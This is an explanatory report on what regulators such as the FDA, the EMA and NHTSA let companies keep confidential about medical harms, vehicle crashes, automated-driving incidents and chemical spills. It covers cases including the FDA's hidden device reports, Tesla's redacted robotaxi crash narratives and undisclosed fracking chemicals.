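### Why a count of reports is not a rate of harm

A surgical device with 1,000 reports of failure can have a lower rate of reported failure than one with 200 if surgeons use it much more often. If they used the first in two million operations and the second in 50,000, the first would have one report for every 2,000 operations and the second would have one for every 250.

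Even those figures may mislead, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. If surgeons reported every failure of the second device but only a tenth of the first's, the true failure rates would be one in 200 for the first device and one in 250 for the second, making the first slightly worse. Publicity can also sharply increase reports about a product that hasn't changed, and one event may produce several reports.

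A report also does not establish what caused the problem. *Polydioxanone implants*, a review of implants made from an absorbable material, counted 1,278 reports of injuries and malfunctions in the FDA's device database, compared with more than 4,000 for one brand of suture over the same period. The reviewers thought 1,278 was a small number given how many patients receive the implants each year. In most cases, nobody had been able to recover the implant, so the reviewers could not tell whether the material or the surgery was at fault.

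A low count can be just as hard to interpret. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about medical software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. The software may have been very safe, or hospital staff may not have realised that a wrong reading came from a faulty program.

To turn counts into rates, an outsider needs to know how many people used each product, but the law often withholds that information. The rule for the files of high-risk devices, on eCFR, keeps production, sales and distribution figures from the public, and drug makers have similar protection. The FDA may publish such figures only if they are combined so that they reveal nothing confidential. Researchers can sometimes estimate use from insurance claims or hospital records, but these estimates are far more useful for prescription drugs than for single-use surgical staplers.

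### Outcomes are public and recipes are not

Four rules determine most of what the public can see. The first, section 20.61, uses the narrow definition of a trade secret that courts apply under Exemption 4, which requires "a direct relationship between the trade secret and the productive process". The number of patients whose livers failed is therefore not a trade secret. The section also protects confidential business information, but a company has only 10 working days to object after the FDA tells it that someone has requested its records. If the FDA rejects the objection, the company has five working days to ask a court to stop the release.

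The second rule, section 20.63, protects patients and the people who report.

Under Section 314.430, once the FDA has approved a new drug, the public may see summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, adverse reaction reports with names removed, and trial plans that contain no protected business information. The FDA may not release manufacturing methods, quality control procedures or the amounts of each ingredient unless the company has already made them public. The full trial data normally stay confidential until a generic competitor could win approval. They then become available on request unless the company can show extraordinary circumstances.

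For devices, section 803.9 lets the FDA publish reports of harm after removing trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private medical details, including the serial numbers of implants. The FDA also generally hides which hospital sent a report. Patients who ask can get all the information about themselves in a report.

| Information | FDA | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Product and maker in a report of harm | Yes | Yes |
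| Reaction and outcome | Yes | Usually |
| Patient's name | Only if it asks | No |
| Name of the doctor who reported | Yes | No |
| Summary of trial results for an approved drug | Yes | Yes |
| Full trial data | Yes | Usually only once a generic could win approval |
| Manufacturing methods and exact formula | Yes | No |
| Sales figures | Yes | Only in combined form |

As with workplace chemicals, companies can usually keep manufacturing details secret without preventing doctors from doing their job. This works less well when the manufacturing itself creates the danger, such as when a factory contaminates a batch. The public then has to rely on the FDA, which can inspect the factory and warn people about the batch without publishing the process.

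### Alternative summary reporting

For about two decades, the FDA also kept millions of device reports out of its public database, for reasons that had little to do with trade secrets. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed this in March 2019. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told its reporters that after scandals over underreporting led to criminal penalties, thousands of device reports began arriving every month. About 15 people had to review them, and many reports were so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". Kessler proposed that makers of certain devices regularly send a spreadsheet of well-known problems instead of filing a public report for each one.

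The idea was reasonable, and the FDA at first published the list of devices but later stopped. Robert Califf, who ran the agency from 2016 to early 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

After a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix removal, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database, MAUDE, for similar failures and found nothing. These staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. But when Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden database.

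The exemption could also give a company an advantage over its competitors. Covidien, a large maker of staplers, used it, while Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not. A consultant told the reporters that sales staff comparing devices for a doctor could print out only the public reports. A device whose maker filed every report publicly could therefore look more dangerous than one whose maker sent most of its reports privately.

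In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme and released its data, covering 5.7 million incidents. Shuren, who headed the FDA's device centre, defended the programme's original purpose in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He wrote that the agency had granted 108 exemptions for well-understood issues, many already described on labels, so that staff could concentrate on new problems.

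The released data partly support him. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* reports 2.4 million incidents involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants, together almost four-fifths of the total, but only about 66,000 involving staplers. Millions of people use the meters and implants, so their large numbers of incidents are not surprising.

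But the database also held 176 deaths, which the programme generally excluded. About two-thirds involved older heart valves for which the FDA allowed an exception. Of the 59 that companies should not have reported this way, only eight appeared to have been corrected in later filings. The devices were also riskier than average. An analysis by the consulting firm Pharm3r, cited in KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*, found that 44% of the devices in the hidden data were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE.

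Surgeons did not necessarily know about a problem that was well known to the FDA. The agency could watch the spreadsheets for a sudden rise in failures, but surgeons needed the totals to choose between two staplers or to keep a second one ready. After the data were released, ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on safety, named misuse of surgical staplers as its top technology hazard and told doctors to have a backup plan. The FDA began reviewing the staplers' safety soon after the first news story, and in 2021 it moved them into a category with stricter oversight.

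These reports of problems such as jammed staplers stayed out of public view without anyone needing to claim trade secrecy. People could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but they had to know the reports existed and then wait up to two years. KFF Health News was told its own requests could take up to 22 months.

Device makers can still file some reports as summaries. When the old programme ended, its replacement already let makers of about 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types, report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. These summaries must now be public and state the number of events, and they cannot cover deaths or serious injuries. Because one entry can cover many events, counting entries gives the wrong total. Under an earlier exemption for lawsuits over pelvic mesh, a single public entry could represent as many as 1,175 injured patients. The FDA later stopped accepting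 those summaries, but at the end of 2019 it still accepted summaries of deaths recorded in some medical societies' registries.

### Faster publication and late reports

The FDA has since made the reports much easier to find. In August 2025 it began publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which was to replace seven databases, including MAUDE, by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that AEMS covers device events back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's public records went back only ten years.

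Daily publication cannot reveal reports that companies have not yet sent. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared when manufacturers learned of an event with when the FDA received the report, using 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within 30 days of learning of the event.

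Manufacturers were definitely late with about 600,000 adverse event reports, or 13.5% of the total. Two-thirds of these arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. They included 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, overstates the number of late reports by opening with a figure of more than 1.2 million that missed the deadline. In over half of those cases the manufacturer gave no valid date, so no one could tell whether the report was late.

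Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. The study could not establish why reports were late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) mentions that companies may be withholding reports or may need time to verify events. Verification might explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is a poor excuse for a delay of six months, since a company can report what it knows and add to it later. Because so few companies are responsible for most of the late reports, the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing them individually.

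Reports filed on time may still omit important facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on machine-learning devices authorised in the US between 2010 and 2023. Many fields were blank, and others were vague or inaccurate. The reports contained nothing about the software's training data, although a system trained on unrepresentative patients may fail for others. The forms were designed for physical products that break and include no questions about training data.

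### Trial reports in Europe

Clinical trials produce evidence earlier than reports from ordinary medical practice, and the evidence is better because researchers know how many people received the drug and can compare them with people who did not. The FDA publishes its own reviews of approved drugs but does not routinely publish the companies' full trial reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, routinely publishes them.

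Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes these reports after deciding on a company's application. The policy defines commercially confidential information as information that is not already public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. It narrows this broad definition by adding that clinical data in general do not qualify. A company must mark each passage it wants to redact and justify the redaction, and the EMA decides whether to allow it.

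The EMA's October 2016 report on the first year of publication covered 50 medicines. The agency had accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. Of the 1.3 million pages it published, 0.01% (roughly 130) contained any such redaction.

This figure is low partly because companies submit manufacturing and clinical trial information in separate parts of their applications, and Policy 0070 covers only the clinical part, so most of the trade secrets were never in the documents. The figure also leaves out redactions to protect patients, which can do more damage to the evidence. The account of how a particular patient died may be the most useful page in a report for a safety researcher, but it is also the page most likely to identify the patient.

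Publishing all this took a lot of staff time. The EMA suspended most of it in December 2018, when Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 products and resumed more widely in September 2023, starting with medicines that contained new active substances.

Anyone in the EU can also request documents under a 2001 law on public access, and two companies went to court over such requests. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop the release of a trial report on Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick tablet for dogs. The EMA had agreed to limited redactions in both cases, but the companies argued that the law should presume each entire report confidential.

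The EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals on January 22, 2020, against its advocate general's advice. It held that the EMA did not have to apply any such presumption. A company that wants secrecy must show, passage by passage, how disclosure would specifically harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable. Seven months earlier, in *Argus Leader*, the US Supreme Court had made secrecy easier to claim by no longer requiring proof of competitive harm.

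The companies' strongest argument was that published trial reports would help rivals. A report shows which doses a company tried, how it measured success and what regulators accepted, so a competitor could use it to plan a cheaper trial and win approval sooner. A competitor could also submit the report to a regulator in a country that gives such data little protection. In the United States, Butler, the FDA's chief operating officer, warns in *Why Protecting Confidential Information is Key to the FDA's "Gold Standard"* that companies would have no incentive to innovate if the agency could not protect secrets that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But his examples are chemical formulas and manufacturing processes, which European disclosure mostly does not cover.

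Other rules already limit what a rival can gain from the published reports. In the EU, a generic maker cannot rely on the original company's trial data for eight years after the original drug is approved, even if it has read them. Policy 0070 also forbids readers to use the reports to support an application for approval anywhere in the world. That condition is hard to enforce outside the EU, so the companies are partly right to worry about other countries.

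Disclosure probably helps competitors design better trials, and some of that help is desirable. If one company learns that a dose damages the heart, a rival that reads the report can avoid giving the same dose to its own volunteers. The first company loses a commercial advantage only because others no longer have to repeat a dangerous experiment.

### Rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. Until 2025 it generally left the company to decide what to tell the public. In a 2015 study, Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and his colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among people who took the drug, but only one of the companies' press releases mentioned it.

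The FDA published more than 200 past letters in July 2025, mostly for products it had since approved. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) reports that the agency began releasing letters for unapproved products in September and planned to publish new ones as it sent them. It redacted trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication. The letters often need redacting because one letter may criticise both the trial evidence and the way the factory makes the drug.

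But section 314.430 generally forbids the FDA even to acknowledge an unapproved application unless its existence is already public, and it restricts what the agency may release from the file before approval. The FDA had long held that it would need to change the regulation before publishing the letters, but it published them without doing so. Ulrich and Lurie, who favour disclosure, concede that the legal basis is unclear. In June 2026, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publication broke the agency's own rules and the federal law on how agencies act, according to *FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

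By then the FDA had apparently stopped publishing the letters. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the president of an advocacy group that wants publication to resume, dates the pause to April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency. In July, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* relayed reports of pressure on the FDA to pause. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, found that publication was still on hold in November. In October, the agency had published a "roadmap" that celebrated its progress on transparency.

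The companies' legal case for secrecy is stronger than their case on the merits. Many tell investors about a rejection themselves, and after that there is little reason to hide the FDA's objections to the safety evidence. Redaction can protect the passages about the factory. The FDA could give disclosure a firmer legal basis by amending section 314.430, after letting companies comment.

Device makers have never been subject to the same disclosure. When the FDA refuses to approve a high-risk device, it explains why in a "not approvable" letter, which it does not publish. Ulrich and Lurie recommend that the FDA treat devices like drugs, since a patient considering a trial of a similar device has just as much reason to know why the agency rejected the first one.

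## What can car makers keep confidential about crashes and defects?

Car makers, like device makers, must tell a regulator about deaths and injuries that people blame on their products. For cars in the US, that regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. The public can read most of these reports, but NHTSA keeps many earlier signs of trouble confidential, such as a rise in warranty repairs to one model's brakes.

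### Early warnings after Firestone

In 2000 the public learned that Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers were failing. Many people had died before NHTSA opened an investigation and Firestone recalled the tyres. NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) attributes the delay to the reporting rules of the time, which required makers to send the agency the bulletins they wrote for mechanics, but not the claims and complaints they received. NHTSA therefore had too little information to spot the defect.

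Congress responded that autumn with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. Larger makers of vehicles and tyres, and all makers of child seats, now send NHTSA "early-warning" data, mostly every quarter. For cars and other light vehicles, NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* sets the threshold for full reporting at 5,000 vehicles a year.

| Data | What the maker sends | Public by default? |
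|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Details of each claim or notice | Yes, without the characters that identify the individual vehicle |
| Property damage | Number of claims | Yes |
| Production | Numbers by model and year | Only for light vehicles |
| Complaints to the maker | Number | No |
| Warranty claims | Number | No |
| Field reports | Number, and copies of those that did not come from dealers | No |
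| Shared tyre designs | List of tyres with the same internal specification but different names | No |

A field report is an account of a failure from the maker's own staff, a dealer or a company that runs a fleet. NHTSA publishes the complaints that drivers send to it directly, but a complaint sent to the maker is only counted in a total that the public can't see.

From 2004 to 2006, about 60 makers of light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million complaints. They had to count complaints whether or not they involved safety, and NHTSA found that the vast majority did not point to a defect.

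### How a company asks for secrecy

A company that wants NHTSA to withhold information outside the secret classes, such as test results it submits during a steering investigation, must apply under Part 512 of the agency's regulations. According to eCFR's *Confidential Business Information*, the company submits a complete copy with brackets around each confidential passage, and a second copy without those passages. It explains why the passages qualify and how long it wants the protection to last. A company official must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of his or her knowledge the information has never left the company.

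NHTSA's chief counsel then decides on the claim. If someone has requested the results under the Freedom of Information Act, the normal deadline is 20 working days. Otherwise, the chief counsel need only act within a "reasonable" time. NHTSA keeps the passages secret until the decision, so even a weak claim can delay publication. A company that loses has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration. NHTSA's head can release confidential information about a possible defect if that would help to warn owners or get the defect fixed, usually after giving the company 20 working days' notice.

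The Supreme Court dropped the 1974 test from Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act in 2019, but as of July 2026 Part 512 still contained it for information that companies must submit. A company can probably rely on the new test, which is easier to meet, because Part 512 also covers information that is "otherwise entitled to protection" under the Act.

### The fight over blanket secrecy

In 2002 NHTSA asked for comments on whether to presume that disclosing certain classes of early-warning data would or would not cause competitive harm, with companies free to argue against a presumption of openness. The final rule instead made several classes confidential outright, which NHTSA had not originally proposed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, arguing that NHTSA had invented an exemption Congress never authorised and had given people no chance to comment on it. NHTSA replied that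 more than 300 manufacturers had filed reports in the first reporting period, and that ruling on each company's request would take staff away from analysing the data.

Leon (2006), in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta*, held that NHTSA could decide confidentiality for a whole class of information at once, since it was applying an existing exemption. But the judge also found that NHTSA had replaced the presumptions with binding secrecy without properly consulting the public, and he sent the rule back. NHTSA then consulted the public properly and in October 2007 adopted much the same confidential classes.

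General Motors (GM) made the car makers' best argument in that second round. It said that no test of a supplier's newly designed part can match hundreds of thousands of miles on the road. The first maker to fit the part learns from warranty claims and complaints how well it lasts, and publishing those data would let rivals learn this without using the part themselves. This is a good reason to keep data confidential when they are mainly about reliability, on which car makers compete, but a poor one when the part can kill someone, because a rival that reads about the part and avoids it is using safety information as it should.

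NHTSA also said that publishing complaint and warranty totals would make it harder to obtain complete data. Harley-Davidson, for example, told the agency that it sought customers' opinions. A company that does this will record more complaints than one that doesn't, so publication could make it look worse. But NHTSA did not weigh these concerns against the value of the data to drivers, because the courts had ruled out doing so under Exemption 4.

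Tyre makers wanted even more secrecy. The Rubber Manufacturers Association argued that the TREAD Act itself barred the release of all early-warning data, including deaths and injuries, unless the Secretary of Transportation found that release would help with a defect or recall. It warned that many claims were only allegations, and that people would blame tyre defects for more deaths than they had caused. This time Public Citizen and the government both opposed the association.

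The D.C. Circuit ruled against the association in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (Garland, 2008). It held that the Act restricted only disclosures under a particular section of vehicle safety law, not those requested under the Freedom of Information Act. The court said that if raw claims might confuse the public, Congress would have to address the problem.

The ruling kept death, injury and property-damage reports public but did not change the other classes. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, had separately petitioned NHTSA to rescind those classes, according to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2008). They were still in the regulations in July 2026.

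### Did early-warning data lead to earlier recalls?

There is little evidence that they did, and NHTSA missed one of the worst defects of the period although it had the data. In some GM cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee hit the key ring. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

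The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that GM had sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports since 2003 on the models affected by its faulty ignition switch. Most may not have involved the switch, but some described the fault exactly. In March 2005 a GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. GM filed this report under engines, a similar one from 2007 under electrical systems, and a bulletin to mechanics about the problem under steering. NHTSA gave makers only 24 codes for classifying reports on vehicles that may have more than 15,000 components, and when makers asked which code to use, its analysts left the choice to them.

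After a fatal Cobalt crash in which the airbags had not opened, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the car's ignition switch turning off. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the switch had probably disabled the airbags. GM passed the report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed the case and missed the connection. NHTSA considered investigating the airbags that November but decided against it and did not record why.

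The trooper had only the wreck and drivers' complaints to NHTSA. The reports from GM employees were in one of the confidential classes, so the trooper could not have found them. Publishing them would not have guaranteed a recall, but at least one outsider was already looking for that evidence and knew what it meant.

The auditors also found failures unrelated to public access. NHTSA relied on what one official called the "honor system" and had never used its power to inspect makers' records for missing reports. NHTSA staff said some makers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". One maker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, which it admitted in October 2014, and a maker of recreational vehicles failed to send the required data for about a decade. NHTSA also had not worked out what results its statistical tests would give if there were no defect, so it could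 not tell whether a result was a warning or due to chance.

The heads of NHTSA's investigation teams thought the complaint and warranty totals were of little use, partly because makers categorised incidents so differently, though NHTSA said in 2007 that complaint totals had sometimes helped it to identify a possible defect. According to NHTSA's staff and a 2008 government review, the field reports were the most valuable early-warning data because they can give an investigator a specific technical reason to start work. NHTSA claimed to have influenced recalls of nearly 9 million vehicles a year since 2000, but that figure does not show how many recalls began with early-warning data or whether the data made any happen sooner.

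Among the classes of information kept secret, field reports have the strongest case for publication, provided that customers' names and design details are removed. Removing them would take a lot of work, because light-vehicle makers submitted more than half a million of these reports in three years.

### What companies must report about automated driving

Quarterly totals are too slow for technology that changes with each software update. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires individual reports of crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must keep watching the road. The order covers a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30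 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the company must report:

- within five days of learning of the crash, if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opens. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing also counts;
- by the 15th of the following month, for other crashes of automated vehicles that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Smaller crashes count if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something.

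A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative of what happened. It must put brackets around the specific words in the narrative that it wants to hide. NHTSA says in the order that it intends to publish everything else and gives no assurance of secrecy, citing the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling. That makes it hard for a company to claim later that it expected the date or place of a crash to stay private. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

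The 2025 amendment, which took effect that June, reduced the reporting burden. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold and dropped crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle with driver assistance needed towing. It kept the three confidential fields. Consumer Reports (2025), a non-profit that tests products, complained that the amendment removed some reporting and did little about companies that underreport. The amended order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 Consumer Reports (2026) supported extending the data collection but objected again to companies redacting the narratives, which help researchers understand how a crash happened.

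### Tesla's missing narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. For most of the following year it marked the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential, so its public reports showed only the words "REDACTED CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION" in place of the narrative. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* notes that no other operator of automated vehicles did this. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all filed detailed accounts. Waymo, Tesla's largest rival, typically describes how each vehicle was moving, where they touched and what was damaged.

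Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 narratives in May 2026. TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) quotes one about a crash in January 2026. The car had stopped, and the safety monitor on board asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took control, drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour, scraping a wing and a tyre. In July 2025 another remote operator drove a Tesla up a kerb and into a metal fence.

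A human was driving in both cases, which changes what the crash count means. These details are embarrassing for Tesla's remote operation but do not show that the software hit anything. Most of the other narratives describe people driving into Teslas, often stationary ones. A rival could learn from the narratives that Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars directly, but hardly anything about how to build a better robotaxi.

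Tesla had argued that disclosure would cause it financial harm, according to Electrek (2026). But its competitors had published the same kind of account, which suggests the commercial risk was small. Most of the narratives also made Tesla look better. Tesla could keep them secret without winning the argument, because under Part 512 NHTSA withholds properly claimed passages until the chief counsel rules. In July 2026 Tesla's newer reports were still readable. Electrek read the narratives of four more crashes and judged that the other party had caused two.

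### Waymo's permit file and its crash record

Waymo reported its crashes openly but went to court to keep parts of its permit application confidential. A company must get a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it offers driverless rides to the public there. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested its application file under the state's public records law. According to the law firm O'Hagan Meyer (2022), Waymo supplied a redacted version, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. Waymo said the redactions covered its methods for basic driving tasks and the way its cars interact with support staff.

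Kennedy recounts in a law journal's blog that the DMV invited Waymo to sue, and Waymo did. Waymo argued that disclosure would have a "chilling effect across the industry", according to the Los Angeles Times (2022), because companies would not invest in California if the state released their secrets. In February 2022 a Sacramento judge ordered the passages kept secret for the time being. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reports that the judge relied on Waymo's detailed declarations, and that the requester, whose identity was not public, never tried to join the case. The ruling is weak evidence that every redaction was necessary, because the person who had objected to them did not argue against Waymo in court.

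Waymo has meanwhile published a good deal about how its cars perform. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

Outsiders can check part of this. They can count Waymo's crashes in NHTSA's public files, read the narratives and redo the comparison with a different estimate of how often humans crash. They need to count carefully, because NHTSA warns that its files can contain more than one report of the same crash. For the number of miles, they mostly depend on Waymo's figure, since the federal order covers only crashes. Waymo also writes the narratives itself, and outsiders cannot see the video or sensor data behind them.

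Choosing which human drivers to compare with is also difficult, because police records miss many minor crashes and crash rates vary by city and type of road. But an 82% reduction means Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. To cancel that advantage, Waymo would have to have overstated the human rate, or understated its own, by a factor of more than five. An error that large is unlikely because other drivers, passengers and the police also know about many of the crashes. The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three in 270 million miles.

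Crash data also leave out near misses. A robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing does not have to appear in NHTSA's files. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the statistics behind Tesla's safety claims. The letter cited former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the company's cars and described cars that nearly struck children or would not pull over for emergency vehicles. The order would not require Tesla to report either event unless it ended in a crash.

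Waymo's permit file could help show how much its cars depend on people, which its crash record can't show. If support staff often help the cars through difficult situations, Waymo's good record is partly due to them, and might get worse if the company had fewer of them per car. Waymo could publish how often staff step in, and for what kinds of problem, without explaining how its software decides to ask for help.

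## When have trade-secret claims hidden a danger, and what limits them?

Nobody has shown that Waymo's permit file contains evidence of a hidden danger. Elsewhere, companies have withheld names and documents that residents, doctors or customers could have used to protect themselves. They often cited trade secrecy, but they also had other reasons to keep quiet.

### The second chemical in the Elk River

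On January 9, 2014, people in Charleston, West Virginia, complained of a chemical smell. State inspectors traced it to a leaking tank at Freedom Industries, a company that sold products for washing coal. According to the Chemical Safety Board, about 10,000 gallons escaped into the soil and the Elk River, a mile and a half upstream of the local water utility's intake. That evening the utility told about 300,000 people not to use their tap water. The order lasted four to nine days, depending on where they lived.

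Freedom gave emergency workers a safety data sheet for one product, crude MCHM, but did not mention a second, "PPH, stripped", which made up 7.3% of the tank's contents. The state heard about PPH on January 21, three days after the last restrictions ended. Freedom's data sheet for PPH described it only as "polyglycol ethers" and withheld the exact identity as proprietary (Denison 2014, *Yet another chemical identified as present in West Virginia chemical spill*). PPH was only a blend of two products that Dow already sold, and Dow's own data sheets contained much more toxicity data than Freedom's, according to Denison's *Another new wrinkle on the “new” mystery chemical in West Virginia spill*.

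The trade-secret claim doesn't explain the 12-day delay. Freedom could have kept the exact name to itself and still told officials that the tank held a second substance that irritates skin and eyes. State law required the company to report everything in the tank. Freedom told a state official that an email had mentioned PPH on the first day but nobody had read far enough down to see it, the Associated Press (2014) reported. Freedom's president, Gary Southern, said someone should have brought it to his attention. When the state issued a new order on January 22, Freedom supplied the full composition the same afternoon, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Freedom verifies two chemicals (Crude MCHM, PPH) in tank*.

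PPH probably did little harm. West Virginia DHHR (2014), the state health department, retested 30 water samples and found no PPH, although the test could not detect less than two parts per million, twice the level officials considered acceptable for MCHM. The National Toxicology Program's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* identifies MCHM as the main contaminant of concern. Health officials studied the records of 369 emergency patients who had symptoms and had been exposed to the water. Thirteen, all with chronic conditions, were admitted to hospital, but nobody could confirm that the chemicals had made any of the patients ill.

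Missing and false information about MCHM did more damage. Its data sheet contained little about toxicity, and the water company at first kept its intake open partly because it had heard that only 1,000 gallons had leaked. The Justice Department later charged Southern and other Freedom officials over failures such as not inspecting the tank or repairing the wall around it, and they pleaded guilty to pollution offences. Elk River was mainly a case of a badly run company that failed to report what it had spilled, although it is often cited as a trade-secret case.

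### Undisclosed fracturing chemicals

Trade secrecy plays a much larger role in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to release oil or gas. Operators list the ingredients of each job on FracFocus, an online registry that began as a voluntary scheme in 2011. Many states now require them to use it, but most let them withhold trade secrets.

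EPA analysed more than 39,000 of these forms. Companies had withheld at least one chemical on 70% of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that this share rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, and was 83% over the whole period. Companies typically withheld between 10% and 25% of the entries on a form.

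The total weight of secret ingredients roughly quadrupled, from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. The increase is less alarming than it sounds because each job used more fluid and companies increasingly claimed secrecy for the sand or ceramic grains that hold the cracks open. But the median weight of the other secret ingredients also rose, from 275 pounds per entry to 1,689.

Companies say that a full list of chemicals would let rivals copy their fluids, which is a reasonable concern about a new additive that took years to develop. To address this, FracFocus encouraged the "systems approach", a format in which an operator lists all the chemicals in the fluid without showing which product each came from. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi used 108,137 forms from 2011 to 2018 to test whether this led to more disclosure. According to Underhill and colleagues' summary, between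 85% and 88% of forms withheld something, depending on the format. If companies had mainly feared that rivals would match ingredients to products, the new format should have made a bigger difference. Some may have wanted to hide a single valuable name, which the format cannot protect. Others may have claimed secrecy out of habit, since few states look closely at the claims.

Trade-secret claims have left people uninformed in an emergency. A few days after a well site in Ohio caught fire in 2014, Halliburton gave firefighters a list of the chemicals that left out those it considered proprietary, according to *An Environmental FOIA*, a law review article. Ohio law allowed this. A woman who lived nearby said doctors later found spots on her husband's lung. Nobody has shown that the fire caused them, and the cause is hard to investigate without knowing what burned.

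A 2022 Colorado law, in effect since July 2023, requires companies and their suppliers to disclose every chemical they use in a well, with no exception for trade secrets. The Colorado General Assembly reasoned that publishing the chemicals separately from the product names would protect proprietary information.

At first many companies did not comply. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret In Colorado* (2025), a report by campaign groups, found disclosures for only 439 of at least 1,114 wells by May 2025. Chevron and its subsidiaries operated more than half of the wells that lacked disclosures. Chevron told The Guardian that it disclosed every ingredient that was not a trade secret, and that its suppliers were responsible for the rest.

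More disclosures arrived that summer, and some listed chemicals that Colorado had banned from fracturing fluid in 2021. The state's regulator accused ten companies of using prohibited additives, according to *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part One* (Oldham, 2025). One of the additives was 1,4-dioxane, which can cause cancer. Four companies replied they had listed the chemicals in error, a fifth denied using any, and another suspected contamination. Kerr McGee said it had found the chemical on its own, stopped using it and told the state.

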